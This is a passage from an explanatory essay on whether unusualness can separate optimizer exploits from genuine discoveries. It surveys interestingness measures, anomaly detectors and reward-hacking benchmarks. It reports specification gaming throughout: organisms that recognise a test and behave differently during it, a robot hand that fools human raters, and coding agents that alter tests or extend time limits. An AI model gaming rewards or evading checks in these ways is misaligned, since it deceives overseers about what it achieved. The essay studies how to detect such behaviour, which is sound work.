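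| Measure | Known items found per run |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.44 |
| HR's novelty | 5.14 |
| Equal mix of HR's measures | 5.93 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.55 |
| Best measure GPT-4o wrote without revision | 9.45 |
| Best evolved measures, averaged over four searches | 23.98 |

Novelty was barely better than choosing at random, while the evolved measures found almost three times as many items as HR's best measure. This is good evidence that a program can learn to recognise the kind of mathematics that people already value. But a concept missing from the textbook received no credit, however good it was, so the search for a measure did not directly reward discoveries.

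The evolved measures gave too much weight to the concept of equality, which filled the theories with redundant or vacuous statements. An optimizer using such a measure could get high scores for statements that no mathematician would want.

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) instead learned from mathematicians' choices. For each theorem in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs, he recorded whether contributors had listed it as a main result, whether it appeared on a curated list and whether it had a name. He then trained a model to predict these choices from features that are available as soon as a theorem is proved.

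Gangloff measured success by AUROC, the chance that the model ranked a chosen theorem above an unchosen one when both were picked at random from the same subfield. Guessing would give 50%. The model reached 78% for main results and 83% for both the curated lists and the named theorems. A language model that had read the proofs did about as well, except on the curated lists, where it did better. Including how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the predictions.

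In this model, theorems scored higher if their proofs were long compared with their statements, drew on several subfields and depended on a long chain of earlier results. They also scored higher if they were novel relative to earlier theorems, but lower if their statements surprised a general language model.

With a single set of weights, the model kept at least 91% of its advantage over guessing for each of the three kinds of choice. This suggests that, at least among mathematicians, interestingness is less subjective than Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their AutoDiscovery ratings.

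The model was much worse at choosing between similar theorems. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of theorems that mathematicians had singled out. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features identified the original in only 33% of cases, compared with 21% for a random choice.

All the theorems in Mathlib have valid proofs, so the model had no faulty proofs to learn from. An optimizer could also exploit one of the model's features, the length of the proof relative to the statement, by padding the proof with unnecessary steps.

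### Compression progress

In *open-ended learning*, programs keep choosing new tasks for themselves, so they have no fixed list of targets. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that such a program should find an observation interesting if it helps the program to compress what it has seen. His measure, *compression progress*, is

interest = L(before) − L(after),

where L is the number of bits the program needs to store its past observations, before and after it learns something new.

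Suppose an observer has stored recordings of 20 falling towers, using 1,000 bits for each. The observer then realises that every tower falls in an arc that depends on its height. Storing this rule takes 500 bits, but each recording now takes only 100, so the total drops from 20,000 bits to 2,500. The compression progress is the 17,500 bits saved. Further towers are less interesting because the observer already knows the rule. Random twitching is never interesting because no rule shortens recordings of it. Compression progress avoids the noisy TV problem for the same reason.

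The skipper's gait is compressible too, because the observer can store one cycle and the number of repetitions. If this saves as many bits as compressing the tower's fall, the two are equally interesting by this measure. But a fall follows a simpler rule than a gait that coordinates several joints, so the exploit could easily score higher than the discovery.

The formula doesn't depend on what people want. Gangloff points out that measures of this kind define interest relative to the program and its history, without comparing the results with what people select.

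### Language models as judges of interest

A program can also keep making progress on tasks that nobody cares about, such as small variations on one it has already mastered. *OMNI* (2023) addresses this by using a language model to pick out the interesting tasks from those an agent could learn. The reasoning is that a model trained on large amounts of human writing may have absorbed people's sense of what is interesting, even though they find it hard to define.

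Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model write new tasks as code. The system finds the most similar tasks in its archive, and a model judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them, for example because it is surprising or worthwhile. The paper likens this to researchers checking the literature before they publish an idea.

Other systems have since applied the same approach to research. Gangloff describes agents that use language models to judge their own research ideas, and mathematical systems from 2026 that rely on the judgments of "critic" agents.

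Researchers have partly measured how well these models represent human interest. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked people with experience of college mathematics to rate how interesting they found competition problems, then compared their average ratings with those of 12 language models. Agreement (R²) ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two halves of the human group agreed at 0.72, so the best models predicted the average rating about as well as other people did.

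The models were worse at reproducing the spread of people's ratings, and only one came close. They also tended to equate interest with difficulty. R² between interest and difficulty ratings was about 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models, compared with an average of 0.47 for individual people. A model used as a judge might therefore rate an elaborate exploit above a simple discovery.

For the walkers, OMNI-EPIC would use a language model to check whether the task "travel as far as possible" was a worthwhile addition to the archive. The task could pass this check and still reward the tower if the code measured the distance to the body's farthest part. A language model used to evaluate the bodies themselves might reasonably rate both the tower and the skipper as interesting, because many people would.

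### When the exploit is more interesting

People who work with optimizers often enjoy their exploits. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) says that the field's many illuminating and funny examples were one of the main inspirations for Lehman and colleagues' collection. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, calls the system's exploits particularly ingenious. One user reported that AlphaEvolve had defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of the list's length. Many readers would find this exploit more interesting than a real discovery such as an improvement to the sixth decimal place of a mathematical constant.

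Ranking results by interestingness could therefore bring exploits to a reviewer's attention, but a high rank would not be evidence that a result was genuine.

Actionability comes closest to separating the tower from the skipper, because it refers to the user's goals. If it means the benefit of building a body, the skipper has a high value because the designers could use its gait in a robot, while they would gain nothing from building the tower.

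The tower is actionable in another way, though, because designers can learn from it that the scorer needs repair. The repair could be worth more than one new gait, since it would improve every later search. If actionability means the benefit of the best available action, the tower might rank first. A reviewer would then need to see whether the recommended action was "repair" or "build" to know which body was the exploit.

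Someone also has to work out what that action is. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin describe KEFIR, a system that looked for unusual changes in healthcare costs and ranked them by how much money a response could save. Its developers had to sort all possible findings into types in advance, and experts specified an action for each type and estimated its chance of success. The University of Regina notes mention two equally specific measures of actionability, one based on the profit a rule could bring and the other on the cost of changing a customer's circumstances, but add that nobody has devised a general method.

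If the walkers' designers listed only one type of finding, "a body scores far more than the others", with the action "build it", the tower and the skipper would get the same estimate. A separate entry for falling bodies would fix this, but the designers would have to foresee that bodies might fall. AlphaEvolve's developers compiled a list of common exploits, which a language model used to check each experiment before it started. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the check caught common exploits, but others still often appeared once the search was running.

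## Could any measure of unusualness separate the two in principle?

Each measure so far has reliably separated the tower from the skipper only when somebody supplied information about what the designers wanted. The following argument shows why no measure of unusualness, however sophisticated, can do without that information:

1. A measure of unusualness calculates a number from an output, its score and some reference data, such as earlier outputs or an observer's predictions.
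2. Whether the output is an exploit also depends on what the designers wanted.
3. Two teams can have the same output, score and reference data but want different things.
4. The measure then gives both teams the same number, so any rule that turns the number into a verdict gives them the same verdict.
5. If the output is an exploit for one team and a discovery for the other, the verdict is wrong for one of them.

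Suppose two teams run the walker experiment with the same scorer and get the same falling tower. One team wants bodies that carry themselves along. The other wants to get a rope across a ditch, so it only needs some part of the body to end up far away. Both teams expected walkers, not a tower. The tower is an exploit for the first team and a discovery for the second, but its distance from earlier bodies is the same for both.

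A language model used as a judge would have the same problem. It might correctly call the tower an exploit for the first team, having learned from its training data that people who reward distance usually want locomotion. Given the same information for the second team, it would reach the same answer and be wrong. The earlier calculation with three hypotheses avoids the problem only because one hypothesis is that the scorer has a flaw, and nobody can say what counts as a flaw without knowing the aim.

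### Real cases with two possible aims

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a reactor that confines plasma, a very hot gas, with magnetic coils. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the coils of a tokamak in Switzerland. The network held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists there had not thought possible. It used coils meant for another purpose, which put the machine under mechanical strain. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the researchers not to use it again, because they feared it would eventually break the machine.

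This was a discovery for someone who wanted to know whether a neural network could hold the plasma at all, but an exploit for someone who wanted a controller for regular use, because the reward left out the strain. Measurements of the plasma would be the same in both cases.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. This is a failure if the experiment is meant to produce stacked blocks, but a good sign if it is meant to test whether a learning algorithm can maximise whatever reward it gets.

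Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players learn to make that kind of move on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, who recalled that shocked players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and people now regard it as brilliant. Krakovna and colleagues write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between" the two kinds of solution.

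*MONA* (2025) explains why people could still trust Move 37. The reward in Go is exactly right because the rules define winning. When a reward might be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be a good one that people had never found, or a bad one that the reward failed to penalise. An observer can't tell which from how strange the strategy is.

### Are exploits more extreme in practice?

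The argument rules out a measure that is right for every aim, but a measure could still be useful for people's usual aims. If exploits tend to be more extreme than discoveries, a very surprising result is more likely to be an exploit, so a reviewer can treat surprise as evidence but not proof.

Some exploits are extreme. Lehman and colleagues describe Robert Feldt's attempt to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it found nearly perfect solutions almost immediately. These solutions applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the values rolled over to zero and the simulator sometimes recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot. In another case, an evolved player of an Atari game used a bug to raise the highest known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

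Other exploits are much less extreme. Dharna and colleagues recount the well-known case of a program that played a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and hitting the same three targets, without finishing the course. On average, it scored only 20% higher than human players.

Discoveries can also look too good to be true. When Babak Hodjat was testing a system that evolves sets of rules, it produced a solution that seemed to have too few rules to do the task correctly. Lehman and colleagues report that the experimenters suspected an exploit, but the solution passed when they tested it on every possible case. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

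The physicist Mario Krenn had a similar experience with a program that designed quantum optics experiments to find complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. Krenn gave it enough equipment to produce two pairs of photons, each entangled in three dimensions, and assumed that nine dimensions (3 × 3) was the limit. According to Dharna and colleagues, the program found a state with ten. Krenn needed several days of discussion with his supervisor to understand that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s, which nobody had applied to this kind of entanglement. The result led to a new way of designing quantum experiments.

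Anyone who uses surprise as evidence therefore needs to know how often exploits and discoveries are this extreme. Suppose a reviewer finds from past projects that 40% of exploits and 10% of discoveries fall in the highest band of surprise. A result in that band is then four times as likely if it is an exploit:

odds of an exploit after seeing the surprise = 4 × odds beforehand.

If exploits and discoveries are equally common, the result has an 80% chance of being an exploit. If there are 20 discoveries for every exploit, the chance is 17%. In both cases, the reviewer would miss the 60% of exploits that fall outside the band.

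These percentages add information about the aim, because someone who knew what each past team wanted had to label its results. They could mislead the team with the rope, because that team would put the towers in the other category. They could also go out of date as designers fix the most obvious exploits.

An experiment by Charles Ofria, which Lehman and colleagues describe, shows how fixing one exploit can leave a subtler one in place. Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves during it. When Ofria made the test inputs as varied as those in the normal environment, the organisms began to skip the tasks that sped up their copying some of the time. One that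 performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still speed up afterwards.

### Can the expectation model include the aim?

Another way to answer the argument is to add the missing information, the aim, as an input to the measure. The earlier prediction of a walker's score from its number of steps did this roughly. The team with the rope would use a different prediction, so the same tower could get a different number.

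This works only to the extent that the aim is fully described. For the Lego blocks, Krakovna and colleagues explain that a fuller description would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

Experts often leave out what seems obvious to them. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that met all the formal requirements and outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In another project, physicists supplied a formula for the energy of a group of carbon atoms to search for new low-energy structures. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the formula to prevent this, and the next result broke a different physical law. An expectation model written by the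 same people at the start would probably have left out the same things as their scorer.

People can also supply the aim by judging examples, without describing it in full. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched clips of a simulated robot hand and chose those in which it came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people knew what they wanted but couldn't tell from the clips whether the robot was doing it, until the researchers added visual cues that helped them judge depth.

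If designers could describe their aim completely, they could use that description as the scorer and avoid exploits. A separate expectation model is most useful when it contains information too slow or expensive to collect for every candidate, such as a person's opinion of a recording.

### Does the scorer reveal what its designers wanted?

A measure might instead infer the aim from the scorer and the circumstances in which someone wrote it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the settings they have in mind:

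P(scorer | aim) ∝ exp(β × V).

Here V is how well the behaviour that the scorer encourages in the original setting would serve the aim, and β is how good the designer is assumed to be at writing scorers. ∝ means "proportional to", across all the scorers the designer could have written. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each possible aim, given the scorer.

The main example is a robot that has to reach a target and prefers dirt paths to grass. Its designer never thought about lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it. When lava appears, a robot that optimises the reward as written drives straight through. The original setting had no lava, so the reward would have worked equally well there even if the designer wanted the robot to avoid it. A robot that uses the formula allows for that possibility, so it plans cautiously and goes around.

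Applied to the walkers, this method could indicate that the scorer may be unreliable for bodies unlike those its designers had in mind, but it could not determine what the designers wanted. If they pictured only ordinary walkers, the scorer would have suited the team that wants locomotion and the team with the rope about equally well, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat aims that would produce similar behaviour in the original setting as equally likely. The skipping gait would raise the same doubt, because the designers might have wanted only conventional walking. A cautious robot merely takes a short detour, but a reviewer who rejected every doubtful body would discard the skipper along with the tower.

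Later changes to the scorer can provide more evidence of what its designer wanted. Karl Sims let his creatures settle before he scored their movement, which is strong evidence that he didn't want them to travel by falling. But he made this change only after he had seen them fall, so a history of repairs is most informative about the kinds of exploit that people have already caught.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general limit on inferring aims. They describe behaviour π as the result of a planner p, which is a person's way of turning aims into actions, applied to an aim R:

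p(R) = π.

For any behaviour and any aim, some planner with that aim would produce that behaviour. Someone who writes a distance scorer might want distance and be good at writing scorers, or want locomotion and have made a mistake. They might also want bodies that stay still and be extremely bad at writing scorers.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that people want exactly what they do. An explanation that reverses both the aim and the planner is also about as simple as the original. For a scorer, the simplest explanation may be that the designers wanted whatever it rewards, in which case no output could be an exploit.

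Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring aims requires assumptions that no amount of observation can supply. They think people share such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assumption about designers is plausible for most engineering projects, but it comes from knowledge of designers, not from how unusual their results are.

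### Rarity depends on the description

Many measures of unusualness have another limit, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the aim. Under these measures, a result is unusual if few others lie near it. For measurements that vary continuously, this means a low *probability density*, the probability per unit of the scale used, so changing the scale changes the density.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how much difference this can make. As an example, suppose the walkers' legs have square cross-sections, and let x be a leg's width as a fraction of the maximum. The density of widths is 2x, so wide legs are more common than narrow ones. An engineer might also describe a leg by its cross-sectional area, which is proportional to x², or by its resistance to bending, which is proportional to x⁴. If f(x) is the new description and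 f′(x) is how fast it increases with x, then

new density = 2x / f′(x).

For area, this is 2x / 2x = 1. For stiffness, it is 2x / 4x³ = 1 / (2x²).

| Description | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 | Rarer leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width, x | 0.2 | 1.8 | Narrow |
| Area, x² | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Stiffness, x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | Wide |

The legs are the same in every row, and each description can be worked out from either of the others.

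Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing how results are described can put their densities in almost any order. When there are at least two measurements, such a change can swap the densities of an ordinary result and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Collecting more data would not help, because both proofs apply even when the observer knows the true density.

Physicists look for unusual particle collisions that might be signs of new particles. They often describe the jets, or sprays of particles, that a collision produces by their masses or by the logarithms of those masses. In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) selected the 1% of simulated collisions with the lowest density under each description. The two selections agreed on only about 20% of events.

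Sorting results into categories avoids densities but involves a similar choice. The same falling bodies may seem common if a reviewer puts them all in one category, and rare if each height gets its own.

Bayesian surprise doesn't have this problem. It depends on the ratios between the densities that rival hypotheses give to the same result, and a change of scale multiplies those densities by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh suggest using ratios to detect anomalies too, by dividing the density of ordinary results by the density of anomalies. If exploits were equally likely to have legs of any width, the ratio would be 0.2 for the narrow leg and 1.8 for the wide one under all three descriptions. But this method requires guessing how exploits are distributed.

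One could reasonably object that some descriptions are better justified than others, and that nobody would choose one just to make a particular leg look rare. Kasieczka and colleagues partly agree, saying that no description is best in advance but that some will be best for a given hypothesis about what the physicists are looking for.

Someone has to choose which features a detector measures, because irrelevant ones can hide an anomaly. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives the example of finding birds with unusually long beaks. The detector must measure beak length, but if it also measures many irrelevant features, their random variation hides the difference. In a simplified model, a detector's sensitivity is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of features, so going from 4 features to 100 cuts it to a fifth. *No Free Lunch* (2023) concludes that choosing features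 requires prior beliefs about which ones are likely to reveal important anomalies.

For the walkers, knowledge of mechanics could justify a description without reference to the designers' aim. A description that separated the energy a body's joints supply from the energy it releases by falling would clearly distinguish the tower from the skipper. But the team with the rope would still want the tower, so whether it counted as an exploit or a discovery would depend on the designers' aim.

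### Errors in both directions

If unusualness is independent of whether a result is an exploit or a discovery, there should be unusual and ordinary examples of both. Of the four cases already described, Feldt's aircraft brakes and Krenn's entangled state were unusual, and the other two looked ordinary.

| | Exploit | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Looks unusual | Aircraft brakes whose enormous force counts as zero | An entangled state with more dimensions than seemed possible |
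| Looks ordinary | A normal-looking map with a photograph hidden in it | A path that differs from the expected one by a single step |

Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which CycleGAN, a system that translates images from one style to another, had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then back into the original photographs. A plain map can't show all the detail in a photograph, so the system hid the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. In one case, it correctly restored black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked solid grey. A fix that a coding program copies from a project's version history can look just as ordinary as that map.

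The path came from digital organisms that evolved to follow a trail of nutrients. They could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected the best ones to go one step too far and take a small penalty. Lehman and colleagues report that one organism evolved a way to count its steps and stopped exactly at the end. It would have looked almost the same as the expected solution if judged by its path alone.

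A reviewer who treated unusual results as exploits would reject the entangled state and accept the map, while one who treated them as discoveries would accept the aircraft brakes and overlook the step counter.

Some results could count as either an exploit or a discovery. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two electrical signals apart, and it eventually did so perfectly. He had hoped for this behaviour, so it was ordinary, but Lehman and colleagues describe the circuit's wiring as extremely unconventional. The circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, and it worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory and relied on peculiarities of that chip. It would be an exploit for a manufacturer who wanted to copy the design onto thousands of chips, but could be a discovery for someone who wanted to know what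 a single chip can do.

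## How well do anomaly detectors find known exploits?

An *anomaly detector* flags cases that are unlike a reference set, without any description of what might be wrong with them. The two teams with the same falling tower show that no such detector can be right for every aim, but one might still catch many of the exploits that most designers would recognise. Researchers have tested this on known exploits in traffic simulations, video games, chatbots and coding. Their detectors differ mainly in their reference sets.

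### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) introduced an early benchmark in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine rewards, most of them significantly flawed, for four simulated tasks, and trained programs on these rewards by reinforcement learning. They also calculated a *true reward*, which represented what they wanted, but did not use it in training.

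In one traffic simulation, self-driving cars share a motorway with simulated human drivers, and some cars join from a slip road. The designers want short journeys, but the flawed reward is the cars' average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge while slowing the others only slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that the many cars on the motorway never had to slow down. The average speed rose, but so did the average journey time, because the cars on the slip road were stuck. In four of the nine cases, the behaviour changed abruptly like this as the networks grew, so the change was hard to predict from smaller networks' results.

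Designers often can't calculate the true reward outside a simulation. Pan and colleagues therefore asked whether a detector could identify the bad *policies*, or rules for choosing actions, from the actions alone. They supplied it with a *trusted policy*, which people had checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. The detector has five steps:

1. Run the unknown policy several times.
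2. At regular intervals, record the probability that it gives to each possible action.
3. Calculate the probabilities that the trusted policy would give to those actions in the same situation.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
5. Combine the distances into one score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

One of the distances is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. If P is the unknown policy's probabilities, Q is the trusted policy's and M is the average of the two, then

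JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL is the divergence that Bayesian surprise uses to compare new beliefs with old ones. The other is the *Hellinger distance*, which compares square roots:

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)².

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (with base-2 logarithms) and the Hellinger distance are both 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. In another of the simulations, a policy decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep the restrictions during a COVID epidemic. Suppose the trusted policy gives these choices probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 on one day, while the unknown policy gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.45 and the distance is 0.33.

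The table shows each detector's AUROC, here the chance that it ranks a random problematic policy as more unusual than a random acceptable one.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging: speed measured only near the junction | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging: speed instead of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
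| Bottleneck: wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID: political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. On the COVID task, the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence did slightly worse than guessing, while the range of the Hellinger distance did very well. A policy that usually agrees with the trusted one but differs sharply on a few days has a low mean and a high range, which may explain the difference. But the range was the weakest of the three detectors on three of the traffic tasks, so a designer without labelled examples would not know which detector to choose.

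The results also rest on only 74 policies, 38 of them problematic, with between 10 and 23 per task. The first task has 7 problematic policies and 3 acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. An AUROC of 81.0% means that the detector ranked 17 of these pairs correctly, and 76.2% means 16, so the difference is a single pair. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the benchmark leaves out those he found ambiguous, which probably made detection easier.

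In the COVID exploit, the larger networks tightened restrictions early, before hospitals showed signs of strain, which kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. Pan and colleagues' true reward penalizes this policy because the public may resent restrictions with no visible cause. Public health officials who were not concerned about political backlash might call it a discovery, but its distance from the trusted policy would be the same.

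Designers might want to use a detector during training to penalise unusual policies. Pan and colleagues warn that the optimizer would then work against the detector as well as the reward, so the detector would have to be hard to evade. For example, if the walkers' designers penalised bodies for moving unlike a trusted walker, evolution might produce towers that swing their legs in the usual rhythm as they fall.

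### Surprising actions and extreme scores

A reference set can also consist of earlier behaviour that seemed normal. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors and ran them on Atari games, simulated robots, grid mazes and tasks designed to encourage exploits. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found exploits in 21.3% of them.

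One of the detectors measures Shannon surprise. It estimates how often each action normally follows the previous two, then calculates an episode's *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the average surprise per action in bits. An average surprise of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, the same as if each action were picked at random from eight equally likely ones. The detector flags an episode whose perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

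Another detector flags extreme scores. Its upper limit is the upper quartile plus three times the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. If the middle half of the walkers score between 9 m and 11 m, the limit is 11 + 3 × 2 = 17 m. The tower and the skipper both score 18 m, so the detector flags both.

A third detector looks for odd patterns in the rewards over an episode, and a fourth checks directly for tampering with the code that calculates them. The remaining two are not anomaly detectors in the usual sense, because they compare the reward with a measurement of the true objective. One looks for an unusual ratio between reward and measurement, and the other looks for a weakening correlation.

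Shihab and colleagues report that the detectors together had a *precision* of 78.4% (the share of flagged cases that are exploits) and a *recall* of 81.7% (the share of exploits that are flagged). Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2PR / (P + R), was 80.0%. Three general-purpose anomaly detectors, which had no measurement of the true objective, had F1 scores between 65.3% and 69.6%.

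Removing either of the two detectors that use the true objective lowered the combination's F1 score to about 76%, while removing the perplexity detector lowered it only to 78.7%. This is partly because the first two detectors target the most common kinds of exploit, which made up 71% of the total. Still, the combination gained most from the detectors that use information about what the designers wanted.

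To obtain that information, five researchers and practitioners proposed definitions of the true objective for each task, then rated them over three rounds until they agreed. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a well-defined objective and is less applicable when people dispute what that objective should be.

A detector's precision can fall sharply when exploits are rare. If the reported rates held for all the labelled episodes, the detectors would flag about 375 exploits and 103 harmless episodes (6% of the harmless ones). If only 1% of episodes contained exploits, the same detectors would flag roughly seven harmless episodes for every exploit, and their precision would be about 12%.

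Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It gives the combined detector's AUROC as 80.8% in one place and 86.3% in another. A classifier trained on the experts' labels had an F1 score of only 60.0%, worse than general-purpose detectors trained on normal episodes. In January 2026, the team revised the paper and renamed it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The new title adds language models and emphasizes testing the evaluator, so the results for the six detectors belong to the first version.

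### Outliers inside a reward model

For chatbots, the scorer is often a *reward model*, a neural network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. A chatbot trained against it may learn to give responses that score highly but that people don't like. Common examples are long, repetitive answers and refusals to answer harmless questions.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked for such exploits in the reward model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts a response before scoring it. Their model, InfoRM, learns a representation that keeps information about people's preferences and discards the rest. In simplified form, training maximises

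I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y),

where X is the text, S is its representation, Y is which response people preferred, and β controls how much the model discards. I is mutual information, the quantity that Zou and Xu used to measure calibrated surprise.

The reference set consists of responses from the chatbot before reinforcement learning began. To measure how far a new response lies from them, Miao and colleagues used the *Mahalanobis distance*:

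D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)].

Here s is the new response's representation and μ is the average for the reference set. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers tend to rise and fall together.

The walkers show why the covariance matters. Suppose taller bodies are usually heavier, with a correlation of 0.9 between height and weight. A body two standard deviations above average in both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. A body two standard deviations above average in height but two below in weight has a distance of 8.9. The second distance is larger because tall, light bodies are very rare, even though each measurement is equally unusual in both bodies.

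If the reference responses follow a bell curve in every direction, we can calculate how often an ordinary response would be at least a given distance from the average. Miao and colleagues flag a response if an ordinary one would have less than a 1% chance of being that far away. They use the share of flagged responses to measure how serious the exploitation has become.

The tests covered four small language models and 15 sets of prompts. Responses that exploited the reward model lay much further from the reference set than other responses did. The share of flagged responses was low early in training with an ordinary reward model, then rose sharply as exploits appeared. In a comparison on one model and one set of prompts, the Mahalanobis distance separated the exploits clearly, while two simpler distances did not.

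The choice of representation mattered just as much. In an ordinary reward model's representation, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to exploits. This fits Le Lan and Dinh's argument that whether something counts as rare depends on how the observer describes it. InfoRM's representation works better, apparently because it draws on people's judgements of quality, which are evidence about the aim.

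GPT-4 labeled responses as exploits using a list of known patterns: excessive caution, failure to address the question, and wordy or repetitive text. The results are therefore good evidence that these faults appear as outliers. But GPT-4 and the detector could both miss an unfamiliar kind of exploit, and the comparison would then count it as a normal response.

An unusually good response might also appear as an outlier. Miao and colleagues made this more likely by removing the most unusual reference responses before estimating the average and the covariance. They did so to make the remaining responses fit a bell curve, but some of the removed responses may have been good.

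They also used the distance in training, as Pan and colleagues had suggested for anomaly detectors, by subtracting a multiple of it from each response's reward. The share of flagged responses stayed low, but this is weak evidence of success, because the training directly penalised the distance used to flag them. GPT-4's preferences are better evidence. On prompts about harmlessness, it preferred responses from the Llama 2 model trained with the penalty in 39.2% of comparisons, and from the one trained without it in 16.3%. On prompts about helpfulness, the difference was much smaller, at 28.2% against 24.2%. The penalty did more good than harm in these tests, but it would also lower a chatbot's reward for finding a new and better way to answer.

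### Comparing transcripts in groups

When a coding agent exploits a test, the evidence is usually in its transcript, the record of its messages and actions. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a collection of 517 such transcripts. Of these, 249 are benign and the rest contain one or more of 54 kinds of exploit. In one exploit, an agent that has to fix slow code extends the time limit instead.

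Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, which average about 26 messages. Its instructions were to invent a realistic project and let the exploit emerge gradually. Three software engineers checked whether each transcript was realistic and whether it contained an exploit, and accepted about 81%.

Deshpande and colleagues gave language models transcripts either one at a time or in groups of five or ten, and asked which contained exploits. GPT-5.2 did best. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for exploits and for benign transcripts, rose from 45% on single transcripts to 63% when it compared them in groups. These percentages are not the share of exploits it found. Random guessing would score about 50% on a collection split almost evenly between exploits and benign transcripts.

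Some models did badly on single transcripts because they flagged too few of them. Claude Opus 4.5 had no false positives but missed most of the exploits. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when transcripts were given in groups of ten, the largest gain of any model tested. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer models may do better.

Deshpande and colleagues measured how well the models identified the kind of exploit. Going from single transcripts to groups of five improved this by roughly 35%, but going from five to ten added little. The models also did better as the share of benign transcripts rose from 25% to 90%, at which point a group of ten would contain only one exploit. The direction of these effects is more certain than their size, because the paper reports that GPT-5.2 scored 61% at identifying exploits in single transcripts, but elsewhere puts every model between 35% and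 41%.

These results suggest that contrast with normal work helps a model notice an exploit. But the models weren't relying on anomaly detection alone, because their instructions explained what an exploit is and gave examples such as deleting tests and writing in the expected answers. They could use the contrast to find odd transcripts and the explanation to decide which were exploits. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, or whether the models would do as well on groups of transcripts from a single task, which is what an optimizer usually produces.

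The models had the most trouble with exploits that they could recognise only by understanding the context, such as padding code to look well documented or misusing a tool to obtain the answer. They scored 0% to 40% at identifying the type of these exploits, compared with 60% to 95% for exploits such as altering tests. People did well on both groups of exploits.

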